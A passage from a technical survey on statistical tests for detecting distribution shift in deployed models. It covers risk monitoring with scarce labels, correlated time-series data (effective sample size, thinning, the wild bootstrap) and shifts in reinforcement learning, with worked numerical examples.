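If true labels keep arriving, even with a delay, the operator can monitor errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas choose a tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ and test the null hypothesis

$$H_0: R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{source}} + \epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

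where $R$ is the model's average loss, such as its error rate. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the source loss from a fixed labelled sample. For the target, they use a lower bound that holds at all times simultaneously, which they can construct with the betting argument. The alarm sounds when the lower bound for the target exceeds the upper bound for the source by more than $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$.

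In one simulation with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, 1,000 labelled source examples gave an upper bound on source error about 2.5 points above the estimate. The lower bound on target error therefore had to exceed that estimate by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network on MNIST digits that were clean, blurred, overlaid with a zigzag line, or moved sideways or up and down. Only the moved digits consistently raised its error by more than the 10-point tolerance, although to a person they look the least damaged of the altered digits.

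This method makes no assumption about the kind of shift. The loss must have an upper limit and the observations must be independent, but with a suitable bound the target distribution can keep changing. In that case the test tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 predictions and then 25%, its average error passes 10% only after another 3,333 predictions. Restarting the test periodically shortens this delay but causes more false alarms.

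When true labels are scarce, a model can supply synthetic ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many synthetic labels with a few true ones. Suppose an AI judge marks 6% of a chatbot's answers as wrong. On a random sample that people also check, the judge marks 5% as wrong and people mark 8%. Adding the 3-point difference to the judge's overall figure gives an estimated error rate of 9%. The true labels correct the judge's bias, and the more closely the judge agrees with people, the fewer true labels the method needs. Methods that use no true labels have to assume that the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A shift can break that assumption, as Su and colleagues found with overconfident image classifiers.

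*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers how to decide what to repair after an alarm. When labels are late or incomplete, its method estimates the model's current performance and how much performance would recover if engineers repaired each problem in the data. A team can then repair the problems that matter most and leave harmless shifts alone.

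## Why the tests were developed for supervised learning first

Most of the monitored models described so far were supervised. One exception was the robot monitored by Luo and colleagues, whose test counts a whole episode as a single data point. Statisticians developed two-sample tests long before anyone used them in supervised learning. Researchers applied the tests to monitoring trained supervised models first and to reinforcement learning later, and they have given several reasons for the delay.

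### Tests older than machine learning

*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the two-sample test to a 1908 paper by Student, the pen name of William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery. An early method for detecting changes over time is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954 and which factories use for quality control. It adds up small deviations from a reference value. If $e_t$ is the measurement at time $t$, $\nu$ the reference value and $k$ a small allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

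$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

Suppose a machine should put 500 ml in each bottle, the allowance is 1 ml and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. If the machine starts putting in 502 ml, the total rises by 1 with each bottle and the alarm sounds at the fifth. If it alternates between 499 and 501 ml, the total stays at zero. CUSUM compares a stream with a reference value rather than a second sample, but it serves much the same purpose as today's drift monitors.

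Statisticians also developed tests for dependent data early on. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, related tests on these chains to the chi-squared tests used for tables of counts. Billingsley (1961), in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*, surveyed how to infer transition probabilities from one long, unbroken record. Ku, Kupperman and Kullback (1962) described a test of whether several records come from the same chain. With two records, this is a two-sample test on trajectories.

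Such a test is simple when there are few states. Suppose a machine is either working or broken. In one record, 10 of 100 working hours are followed by a breakdown, and in another, 20 of 100 are. The chi-squared statistic for these counts is 3.92, just above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. The hours in each record depend on one another, but after each working hour the machine has the same probability of breaking down, regardless of what happened earlier.

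So dependence alone did not stop people from testing trajectories, but counting transitions becomes impractical when there are many states. A robot with eight sensor readings, each divided into ten bands, has 100 million possible states, and most of them would never occur twice in a record.

Modern kernel tests were also first motivated by problems outside supervised learning. Gretton and colleagues' two main motivations were checking whether biologists could pool gene-activity measurements from different laboratories and matching the columns of two databases without knowing which corresponded. Eleven years later, the talk *Kernel Methods for Two-Sample and Goodness-Of-Fit Testing* (Gretton, 2023) used a comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1 as its "real-life example". By then, image collections made for training classifiers had become a standard way to demonstrate the tests.

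### How researchers described the gap

Rabanser and colleagues ended their 2019 study by listing shift detection for online data as an open question, because a method would have to deal with "the high degree of correlation between adjacent time steps". They also named text and graphs as areas for future work, so the experiments had left out more than reinforcement learning.

A year later, Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, wrote that "no established method exists for comparing dynamical systems", meaning systems whose state evolves over time. They knew of kernel tests for dependent data, but those tests assume that dependence fades in ways that it may not in many such systems. Control engineers also had ways to compare systems, but these usually require a model of each system and often assume that it is linear. Solowjow and colleagues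 applied their test to motion-sensor data from people walking with and without a knee brace, so the lack of an established method affected medicine and engineering as well as reinforcement learning.

In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to develop statistically sound tests for stationarity in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded data without trying new actions. Stationarity means that the transition dynamics and the rewards for given actions stay the same over time. One of their examples is a phone app that prompts trainee doctors to be more active. The doctors may get used to the prompts or tire of them, so a policy that helped in July could do harm by spring.

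Their claim to be first is narrow. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) had already introduced a test for falling rewards in a trained agent. That paper cites work from 2016 on detecting changes in an agent's environment. The 2016 work requires a known model of the transitions and full observation of the state.

Li and colleagues also offer a social explanation, that statisticians had only begun to engage with reinforcement learning. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, repeats this point and adds that methods for testing reinforcement learning's basic assumptions "remain underexplored" despite decades of research. Shi co-wrote both papers, so the two statements are not independent evidence. A shortage of reinforcement learning researchers does not explain the lack of tests, since by Shi's count 255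 of the 2,609 papers accepted at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning studied the subject.

More recent work has narrowed the gap. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists several benchmarks and detectors for reinforcement learning from 2021 onwards and describes the field as "no longer devoid of resources". Most of these evaluate individual time steps or transitions, not whole samples.

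### Independent data from outside the model

The best-supported reason for the delay is that supervised data come closer to meeting the tests' assumptions. Gretton and colleagues pose the two-sample problem for i.i.d. samples, and Solowjow and colleagues write that a system's dynamics inevitably violate this assumption. Greenberg and Mannor make the same objection to common sequential tests, including Page's. An agent's rewards are usually correlated from one step to the next, and their distribution changes during a task.

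A researcher with a fixed set of images can satisfy the assumption by splitting them at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable even if the original collection contained sequences of similar pictures. A researcher comparing two runs of a robot can't do this, because the moments within each run have to stay together.

Supervised data are often correlated in practice too, as when one patient has several mammograms. Supervised and reinforcement learning therefore differ in degree here, and the difference is largest in benchmarks.

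A second reason is that, as Mittag and colleagues point out, a classifier's test inputs typically come from outside, whereas an agent's policy "actively contributes to generating its future input distribution". Misreading one patient's X-ray doesn't change the next patient's X-ray, but a warehouse robot that turns left instead of right may change everything it observes afterwards.

This contrast also has exceptions. Rabanser and colleagues note that people use model predictions to drive "consequential decisions". Some of those decisions presumably change later data. A sepsis alert may lead to early treatment, which alters the patient's next blood test. A shop's recommendations determine which products customers can see and click on. A classifier that influences its own inputs this way has some of the same difficulties as an agent, although its influence is usually less direct.

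### Classifiers, labels and rewards

One of the two practical reasons Rabanser and colleagues give for testing supervised models is that a trained classifier can also serve as a shift detector, even if engineers built it years earlier.

That made the method easy to adopt, but it does not explain why reinforcement learning lagged behind, since many agents also contain a trained neural network whose action probabilities or internal features a test could use. A more plausible explanation, though an inferred one, is that agents had no equivalent of Lipton and colleagues' label-shift argument, which shows exactly how a change in a classifier's predictions reflects a change in how often each label occurs. When an agent starts choosing different actions, the environment may have changed, or the agent may have reached a part of the environment it rarely visits.

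The second reason is that obtaining labels for all the target data would be prohibitive, which makes a warning based on inputs alone valuable.

Reinforcement learning often has a more direct signal in its rewards. Greenberg and Mannor monitor these, partly because doing so requires neither a model of the environment nor access to what the agent observes. Rewards may have reduced the demand for tests on inputs, though Greenberg and Mannor do not draw this inference. But rewards are harder to obtain outside a simulator. A warehouse can count delivered parcels automatically, but a self-driving car cannot directly measure its passengers' comfort. Rewards also fall only after performance has suffered, while a change in the inputs might give earlier warning.

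### Benchmarks and simulators

Image datasets also made controlled experiments easy. Rabanser and colleagues could produce a shift by rotating images or removing some images of the digit zero. According to Mittag and colleagues, benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection still typically use image classifiers or static datasets with few variables.

Shifts are also easy to create in reinforcement learning, though testing with them takes more work. Greenberg and Mannor changed the gravity, the body mass and the penalty for movement in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Any researcher can reuse a rotated photograph to test any classifier, but after a change in gravity the agent has to run again, because each altered step affects the following ones. Mittag and colleagues can imitate a faulty sensor by editing a stored recording, but they rerun the simulator for faults in the agent's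 actions or in the dynamics. This extra work may have slowed the development of shared benchmarks, although none of these authors says so.

Simulators may also have made tests seem less necessary. Li and colleagues note that stationarity is a valid assumption in online video games, where reinforcement learning had some of its best-known successes. If researchers train and score an agent in the same game, the transition dynamics are identical by design, so there is no change in the environment to detect. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) indirectly support this explanation. They write that earlier recommendations for evaluating agents reliably did not assume any shift at test time, and they cite evidence that agents can overfit to their training environment. The claim that training and scoring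 agents in the same environment delayed shift tests is again an inference.

### Measuring the effect of a known shift

Fujimoto and colleagues assume that a shift exists and measure its effect on an agent's returns (its total reward per episode), rather than trying to detect the shift. They argue that averages can hide this effect. In their hypothetical example, three agents all have an average return of 10, but one performs steadily while another goes from the highest return to the lowest as conditions get worse.

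If the experimenter controls when the shift begins, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend comparing the agent with a copy of itself that never experiences the shift. They use difference-in-differences, a method from economics and medicine:

$$\mathrm{DiD} = (\bar X^{\text{shifted}}_{\text{after}} - \bar X^{\text{shifted}}_{\text{before}}) - (\bar X^{\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - \bar X^{\text{control}}_{\text{before}}).$$

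Here $\bar X$ is the average return in each period. In a deterministic simulator, a fixed random seed makes both copies behave identically until the shift, so the two "before" terms cancel. If the control copy averages 20 afterwards and the shifted copy averages 12, the shift has reduced the average return by 8 points per episode. A simulator lets researchers observe the same agent with and without the shift, whereas they can never observe the same person or animal both with and without a treatment.

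Fujimoto and colleagues tried this on nine Atari games with agents trained by two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO. Each agent played 100 games, and from the halfway point an adversary altered every image to mislead the agent. Returns generally fell as the attacks grew stronger. PPO usually lost at least as much as A2C, and far more in Qbert and Space Invaders.

Their second procedure is for shifts that arrive at unknown times. It fits a trend to the agent's recent returns and forecasts the next 100 episodes, with a range that should contain 99% of future values. The forecast $h$ episodes ahead is

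$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the current level, $b_t$ is the current slope and $\phi$, a number between 0 and 1, makes the trend flatten out. With a level of 10, a slope of −0.2 and $\phi = 0.9$, the forecast never falls below 8.2. If returns really kept falling by 0.2 per episode, they would drop by 20 points over 100 episodes, so the method can badly underestimate steady deterioration when $\phi$ is too low.

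When the attacks came at random, PPO had the higher forecast in most games, although the ranges for the two algorithms overlapped in every game except Pong. This seems to contradict the first result. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO recovers between attacks. The two procedures also measure different things. The first measures how much an agent loses relative to its own normal score, so an agent that always scored zero would look perfectly robust. The second compares the scores themselves, and PPO normally scores higher than A2C in all of these games.

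The shift can also come from other agents. In a simulated power grid, Fujimoto and colleagues took five agents that had learned to cooperate and replaced some of them with agents from another group that had reached a similar score. Replacing one or two made little difference, but replacing three sharply reduced the group's returns. A single untrained replacement reduced them even more.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not account for environments with random outcomes. Outside a simulator, operators have no identical run without the shift to use as a control, so they must compare separate records and decide whether the differences exceed ordinary variation.

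## Correlated data within a trajectory

Two records of the same unchanged system can differ far more than two independent samples of the same size would. A warehouse robot near the loading dock now will probably still be there a second later, so the next reading adds little new information. A two-sample test that treats every reading as independent therefore overstates the evidence for a shift and raises too many false alarms.

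### What 1,000 correlated steps are worth

Suppose a sensor reading follows

$$X_{t+1} = \rho X_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \rho = 0.95,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with mean zero. Each value keeps 95% of the last one, so two readings $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$. That is still 0.60 after ten steps and 0.08 after fifty.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single reading. The variance of the average of $n$ readings is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by $n^2$. If the readings are independent, only the $n$ pairs of a reading with itself contribute, and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Here each reading also covaries with those before and after it, and in a long series this gives

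$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho^k\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, the last fraction is 1.95/0.05 = 39. The average of 1,000 readings therefore varies as much as the average of 1,000/39, or about 26, independent readings. This equivalent number of independent readings is called the effective sample size.

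Now compare two separate records of 1,000 steps from this same process. An ordinary test of equal means assumes that the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/1000} = 0.045\sigma$, so at the 0.05 level it reports a shift when the difference exceeds 1.96 times that, or $0.088\sigma$. The true standard deviation is $\sqrt{39} = 6.24$ times larger. The threshold is therefore only 1.96/6.24 = 0.31 true standard deviations from zero, and the false alarm rate is

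$$2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{39}}\right)\right] \approx 0.75.$$

The same calculation for other values of $\rho$ shows how quickly the problem grows.

| Share of the last value kept, $\rho$ | Effective size of 1,000 steps | False alarm rate at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 111 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 53 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 26 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 89% |

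Longer records do not lower the false alarm rate, because the factor of 39 does not depend on $n$. Recording more often raises the false alarm rate. If the sensor takes two readings in the time it used to take one, each reading keeps $\sqrt{0.95} = 0.975$ of the previous one. The 2,000 readings are still worth about 26 independent ones, but the rate rises to 82%.

The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. If the noise is normally distributed, the squared readings have a correlation of $\rho^{2k}$, so the same 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 51 independent points for estimating the variance. A kernel test is sensitive to many features of a distribution at once, and no single effective sample size applies to all of them.

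Economists face the same problem. Hounyo and Kim (2025), in *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence*, compared the performance of employees at home and in the office, and US unemployment and inflation before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Several differences were strongly significant in ordinary t-tests, but none remained significant at the 0.05 level once they allowed for correlation over time. To do this, they replaced the usual variance in the t-test with an estimate of the long-run variance, which is the sum of a series' covariances at all time lags ($39\sigma^2$ in the example above). Their method compares only averages, so it would miss a change in spread.

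### Why shuffling time steps fails

A permutation test needs no formula for the standard deviation, but it fails for the same reason. The 2,000 readings are not exchangeable, because shuffling them breaks up the long stretches in which the series stays high or low. Each shuffled group gets a few readings from every stretch, so the highs and lows cancel, and the two averages differ by more than $0.088\sigma$ only about 5% of the time. In the real records, a whole high stretch falls in one sample, and the averages differ by more than that 75% of the time.

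Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured this effect for the MMD. They drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution with a Gibbs sampler, which updates one coordinate at a time, so each point depends on the previous one. When they compared two samples of 500 points from the same distribution, the permutation test falsely detected a shift in 68% of trials. The formula above gives a similar false alarm rate, 61%, for a test of equal means. In this sampler, each coordinate has a correlation of about 0.875 between consecutive points, so 500 points estimate the mean only as precisely as about 33 independent points would.

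### Mixing

Most methods for a single long record rely on mixing, the fading of dependence between two points of a trajectory as the time between them grows. A common definition compares the actual joint distribution of past and future with the joint distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$\beta(a) = \sup_s \left\lVert P_{\text{up to } s} \otimes P_{\text{from } s+a} - P_{\text{both}} \right\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

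Here TV is the total variation distance, $\otimes$ joins two distributions as if they were independent, and $a$ is the gap between past and future. The process is $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(a)$ goes to zero as $a$ grows.

This definition is strict. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) points out that mixing conditions can fail even for simple series in which each value is a fraction of the last plus noise. In a standard example, each value is half the last one plus the result of a coin flip, 0 or 1. The correlation halves at every step, but the dependence never fades under the strict definition, because the exact value, written in binary, contains the result of every past flip.

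Such tiny traces do not count under weaker definitions of mixing. Chwialkowski and colleagues use $\tau$-mixing, which measures how far the future values would have to move to become independent of the past. In the coin example, that distance halves at every step.

A series can be stationary, which here means that its distribution stays constant over time, without mixing. Solowjow and colleagues give the example of a point that starts at a random place on a circle and moves a twentieth of a turn at each step. Its distribution never changes, but it does not mix because its present position determines all its future ones.

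### Thinning

If dependence fades, points far enough apart are nearly independent. Thinning means keeping only such points. Solowjow and colleagues estimate the necessary gap from the data:

1. Record several independent trajectories.
2. Choose a gap $a$ and take two points that far apart from each trajectory.
3. Measure the dependence between the first and second points with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This is the MMD between the actual distribution of the pairs and the one they would have if their two members were independent.
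4. Increase $a$ until the HSIC falls below the threshold of an independence test.
5. Keep only points that far apart in the records to be compared, and run an ordinary MMD test on them.

The method needs several trajectories because pairs from different trajectories are independent of one another, so the usual theory applies to the HSIC.

Solowjow and colleagues illustrated this with a slowly mixing two-dimensional linear system. Its first 100 states clustered in one region, but states 75 steps apart spread over the whole stationary distribution. They also generated 500 random linear systems and set aside 81 that needed a gap of more than 200 steps. For the rest, they compared thinned points from each system with independent draws from its stationary distribution, and the test raised only four false alarms.

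Points may still be dependent even when they are far enough apart that the test no longer detects it. According to the matrix that Solowjow and colleagues give for the two-dimensional system, one combination of its coordinates keeps 0.977 of its value at each step. Points 75 steps apart therefore still have a correlation of about 0.18 in that combination, and a test of equal means on it would raise false alarms about 10% of the time. That is twice the nominal rate, though much lower than the rate for neighbouring steps.

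Ignoring the gap altogether is much worse. Solowjow and colleagues ran the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model, from two different starting points. When they compared 100 closely spaced points from each run, the test wrongly reported a difference 51% of the time. With points 20 time units apart, the false alarm rate was 2.7%, and the test detected a change in one of the system's parameters 95% of the time. That took 300 points from each run, so each run lasted 6,000 time units.

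Real data may be too short for this. The motion-sensor recordings of people walking with and without a knee brace had about 14,000 points each. Dependence took roughly five footsteps to fade, and Solowjow and colleagues used a gap of 400 points, which left 25 points per recording. They write that a gap of about 600 would have fitted their theory better but would have left only about 17. They then gave each recording the label of the one closest to it in MMD, which was correct 95.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the better of two standard classifiers. This shows that 25 points can be enough to recognize a brace, but it does not measure false alarms, because they used the MMD as a distance and not as a test.

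Thinning also wastes some information. In the series with $\rho = 0.95$, the correlation falls below 0.05 after 59 steps. Keeping every 59th reading reduces 1,000 readings to 17, while the average of all 1,000 is about as precise as the average of 26 independent readings.

### The wild bootstrap

The wild bootstrap keeps every point and changes how the test sets its threshold. In the version by Chwialkowski and colleagues for two samples of equal size $n$, each pair of time steps contributes the term

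$$h_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j) + k(x'_i,x'_j) - k(x_i,x'_j) - k(x'_i,x_j),$$

and the average of all $n^2$ terms is an estimate of the squared MMD. To find out how large this average can get without a shift, the test does the following:

1. It generates a random series with mean zero and variance one, $W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\;\epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is standard normal noise. The number $\ell$ determines how many steps the correlation of this series lasts.
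2. It multiplies each $h_{ij}$ by $W_iW_j$ and averages the results.
3. It repeats this many times with new random series and takes the 95th percentile of the averages as the threshold.

The simpler problem of estimating a mean shows why this works. If $X_t$ has mean zero, the covariance of $W_tX_t$ at each lag is the covariance of $X_t$ multiplied by the correlation of $W_t$ at that lag. If $W_t$ changes much more slowly than $X_t$, that correlation is close to 1 wherever the covariances of $X_t$ are large, so the products have nearly the same long-run variance as the original series. When there is a real shift, the values of $W_t$ cancel it on average because they are positive as often as negative, so the simulated values stay small even though the true statistic is large.

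The next table shows the false alarm rates that Chwialkowski and colleagues found at a nominal level of 5%. The sounds were synthetic tones in which each period closely resembled the one before, and each data point was one period of 20 values. They tried three versions of the bootstrap for the first three rows.

| Comparison without a shift | Permutation test | Wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent points and independent points | 4% | 1–7% |
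| Independent points and Gibbs sampler | 53% | 5–11% |
| Gibbs sampler and Gibbs sampler | 68% | 6–11% |
| Sounds, 300 and 200 periods | 97.0% | 14.5% |
| Sounds, 600 and 400 periods | 96.5% | 12.0% |
| Sounds, 900 and 600 periods | 99.5% | 11.4% |

The bootstrap removes most of the false alarms, but it still raised more than twice the nominal number on the sound data. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely long series. When the tones did differ, it detected the difference in 60%, 90% and 99.5% of trials as the sample size increased.

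The bootstrap's results depend heavily on $\ell$. For the mean of the series with $\rho = 0.95$, setting $\ell = 20$ gives the products a long-run variance of about $20\sigma^2$ instead of $39\sigma^2$, and the false alarm rate is roughly 16%. With $\ell = 100$, the variance is $33\sigma^2$ and the rate drops to about 7%. But $W$ then changes so slowly that it contains only about five independent values in 1,000 steps, which makes the threshold erratic.

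Diz-Castro and colleagues found the same trade-off in kernel tests of whether two series are independent of each other. For strongly correlated series, independent multipliers gave false alarm rates of 61% to 92%. With 1,000 points and multipliers correlated over about 40 steps, the rates fell to between 5.6% and 6.7%. With only 100 points, the rates were still 10% to 15% at the longest correlation they tried. With the same setting, one of the tests rejected only 0.3% of the time on data with no correlation over time, so it probably has less power there. They describe choosing the correlation length automatically as an open problem.

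One practical compromise is to thin the data a little and use a bootstrap that accounts for the remaining correlation. Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton tried this in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (2016), where they tested whether correlated draws came from a given distribution. A bootstrap suited to independent data gave p-values that were too small, and one suited to the strong correlation had little power. Keeping every 20th point and using a moderately correlated multiplier series gave correct p-values and good power. They recommend thinning until neighbouring points have a correlation below 0.5.

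### Tests that avoid the bootstrap

Ghoshal and Shao (2026), in *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding*, object that bootstrap methods are slow and sensitive to such settings. Their kernel test for a change in a series' distribution uses the first and last parts of the record to find a function whose average differs between them. It then evaluates this function at each time step in the middle part and checks whether the average of the resulting values changes at some point.

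The test divides the apparent change by a measure of how much the running total of these same numbers fluctuates, a technique called self-normalization. Strong correlation enlarges both in the same proportion, so its effect cancels. One table of thresholds therefore works for every series that mixes fast enough, with no need to estimate the long-run variance. The drawback is that the test uses the first and last parts of the record only to choose the function.

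Ghoshal and Shao applied the test to the quarterly growth of US gross national product from 1947 to 2002, which a textbook had modelled as stationary. The test found a change, with a p-value of 0.01, and placed it in the first quarter of 1979.

Two other kernel-related papers address related problems. *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2026) tests whether points in a series depend on earlier ones, so it could be used to check thinned data. *Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) adapts the wild bootstrap to series whose distribution changes over time, but it tests whether series are independent, not whether two samples have the same distribution.

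### Whole episodes as data points

If the data consist of many separate episodes, a test can count each episode as one data point, as Luo and colleagues did with taxiing aircraft. The tester either reduces each episode to a few numbers, such as the average and spread of a reading, or compares entire episodes with a kernel. A permutation test then shuffles whole episodes between source and target.

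If nothing has changed, episodes are exchangeable when they are independent, have the same distribution of starting states and come from the same fixed policy. The limit on false alarms then holds exactly, even for small samples and however strong the correlation within an episode. The method does not require mixing or stationarity within episodes.

It leaves few data points, however. With three episodes on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, as in the permutation test worked by hand earlier. With five on each side, it is 2/252, or 0.008. A large stock of source episodes lowers this limit, but detecting a modest shift still takes several target episodes. Each episode's summary is available only when the episode ends, so if a robot completes one episode per battery charge, an alarm may take days.

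Reducing each episode to its average can lose little power, even though it leaves far fewer data points. Suppose each side has ten independent episodes of 1,000 steps from the series with $\rho = 0.95$, and the mean shifts by $0.2\sigma$. A t-test on the ten averages from each side has a power of about 0.58. A test that used all 20,000 steps and the exact long-run variance would have a power of 0.63. But averages cannot show a change that doesn't affect the mean, such as wider swings around it, so the tester has to choose summaries that would reveal the changes that matter.

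Counting episodes also accounts for variation that thinning misses. If the robot carries a different load in each episode, all the readings from one episode share that load, so they are dependent however far apart they are. Episodes can also depend on one another. If three robots supply a hundred episodes each, episodes from the same robot may resemble one another, as digits by the same writer do in MNIST.

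Hounyo and Kim discuss a related method for a single unbroken record, which Ibragimov and Müller published in 2016. It divides the record into a few long blocks and compares the blocks' averages. In the series with $\rho = 0.95$, the averages of neighbouring blocks of 100 steps have a correlation of about 0.12, so treating them as independent does much less harm than treating single readings as independent. Hounyo and Kim write that their bootstrap can be more accurate when the correlation is strong or the samples are small.

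### Slow mixing, drift and changes within an episode

If a process mixes very slowly, no method can recover much from one record. With $\rho = 0.999$, 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 1.4 independent points. Thinning would leave one point, and the wild bootstrap would need $\ell$ to be much longer than the dependence but much shorter than the record, which is impossible here. A long run of high values in such a series looks just like a shift, and telling the two apart requires more records or a much longer one. For the point on the circle, even a longer record does not make thinning work, but Solowjow and colleagues' procedure reveals the problem because the HSIC never falls below its threshold.

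Other processes never settle into a constant distribution. Solowjow and colleagues assume that the system has reached its stationary distribution, and the bootstrap by Chwialkowski and colleagues also requires a stationary series. Many episodes violate this assumption by design. For example, a robot may start each episode with a full battery and stop when it is empty. If the source record covers the first hour and the target record the second, a test will correctly detect a difference in battery levels, even though neither the robot nor the warehouse has changed. Comparing whole episodes avoids this problem because each one contains the entire discharge. This approach fails if the drift carries over from one episode to the next, as tyre wear does, because the episodes are then no longer exchangeable.

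A change partway through an episode mainly reduces the tests' power. Suppose a wheel starts to slip 900 steps into an episode of 1,000 and raises the reading by $\sigma$ from then on. The episode's average rises by only $0.1\sigma$, about half the ordinary standard deviation of episode averages. Thinning with a gap of 59 would keep one or two of the affected readings. The wild bootstrap would use all 100, but they carry only about as much information as three independent readings.

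If such changes matter, the tester can divide every episode into segments and compare each segment only with the same segment of other episodes. Shuffling whole episodes still gives a valid p-value for each segment, and a Bonferroni correction accounts for testing several segments. In the example, the average of the last 100 steps has a standard deviation of $0.56\sigma$ between episodes, so the slip would shift it by 1.8 standard deviations instead of half of one. Greenberg and Mannor's test for falling rewards also uses the correlations within episodes.

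## Data that depend on the agent's policy

Comparing whole episodes accounts for dependence over time only if one fixed policy produced them all. An agent's actions affect the data it later collects, so two policies can produce different data in the same environment. Whether two datasets have the same distribution and whether they came from the same environment are therefore separate hypotheses, and an ordinary two-sample test checks only the first.

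### Two states and two policies

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" is meant to keep the agent where it is, and "move" is meant to take it to the other state. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise has the opposite effect. An agent whose policy is to seek A stays when in A and moves when in B. From either state, it is in A at the next step with probability 0.9, so it spends 90% of its time there. An agent whose policy is to seek B spends only 10% of its time in A.

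With 100 steps from each policy, the expected counts give a chi-squared statistic of 128, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. Under each policy, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the present state, so the steps are i.i.d. and correlation between them cannot explain the result. The two distributions do differ, but that does not show that the environment has changed.

The opposite error is also possible. Keep the A-seeking policy, but let "stay" now succeed with probability 0.95 and "move" with probability 0.45. If $p$ is the long-run share of time in A, then

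$$p = 0.95\,p + 0.45\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.9.$$

The agent still spends 90% of its time in A. It enters B half as often as before, but each visit lasts twice as long, 2.2 steps on average instead of 1.1. Comparing the share of time spent in each state cannot detect this change, however long the record is.

The change may not show in the rewards either. If the agent earns a point for every step in A, its average return over 100 steps is 90 in both environments, although the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 5.2. The change is obvious in the transitions, though. In 1,000 steps the agent tries "move" about 100 times, and it succeeds about 90 times in the old environment and 45 times in the new one.

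### What can change in one step

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five parts. Let $o$ be what the agent observes in state $s$, $a$ its action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. Then

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

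The factors describe the state, the observation, the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward. At the start of an episode, $p(s)$ is the distribution of initial states. After that, each state comes from the previous transition, so later states result from the other factors.

The next table shows where a change in each part would appear if the record contains the true states and the agent is not learning.

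| What changed | States visited | Next state, given state and action | Reward, given the step | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Yes, at least early on | No | No | Often |
| Observations | Often, because the agent acts differently | No | No | Often |
| Policy | Usually | No | No | Often |
| Transition dynamics | Usually | Yes, where the agent tries the action | No | Often |
| Reward rule | No | No | Yes | Usually |

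Returns are the least specific evidence because any of the five changes can lower them. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms in a simple grid world and changed one part after 250 episodes. Every change lowered every algorithm's success rate compared with runs without a change, but the size of the drop depended on the algorithm. When stationary obstacles began to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 96% to 80%, and PPO's fell from 73% to 46%.

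The apparent cause also depends on what the log contains. A faulty motor appears as a change in the transition dynamics if the log records the command sent to the motor, but as a change of policy if it records the movement the motor made.

If the true state is hidden, changes can cancel out in the observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but someone has mirrored the camera. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so no test on the robot's first observations can detect either change. Once the robot moves, its movements appear mirrored, which can reveal the change to the camera.

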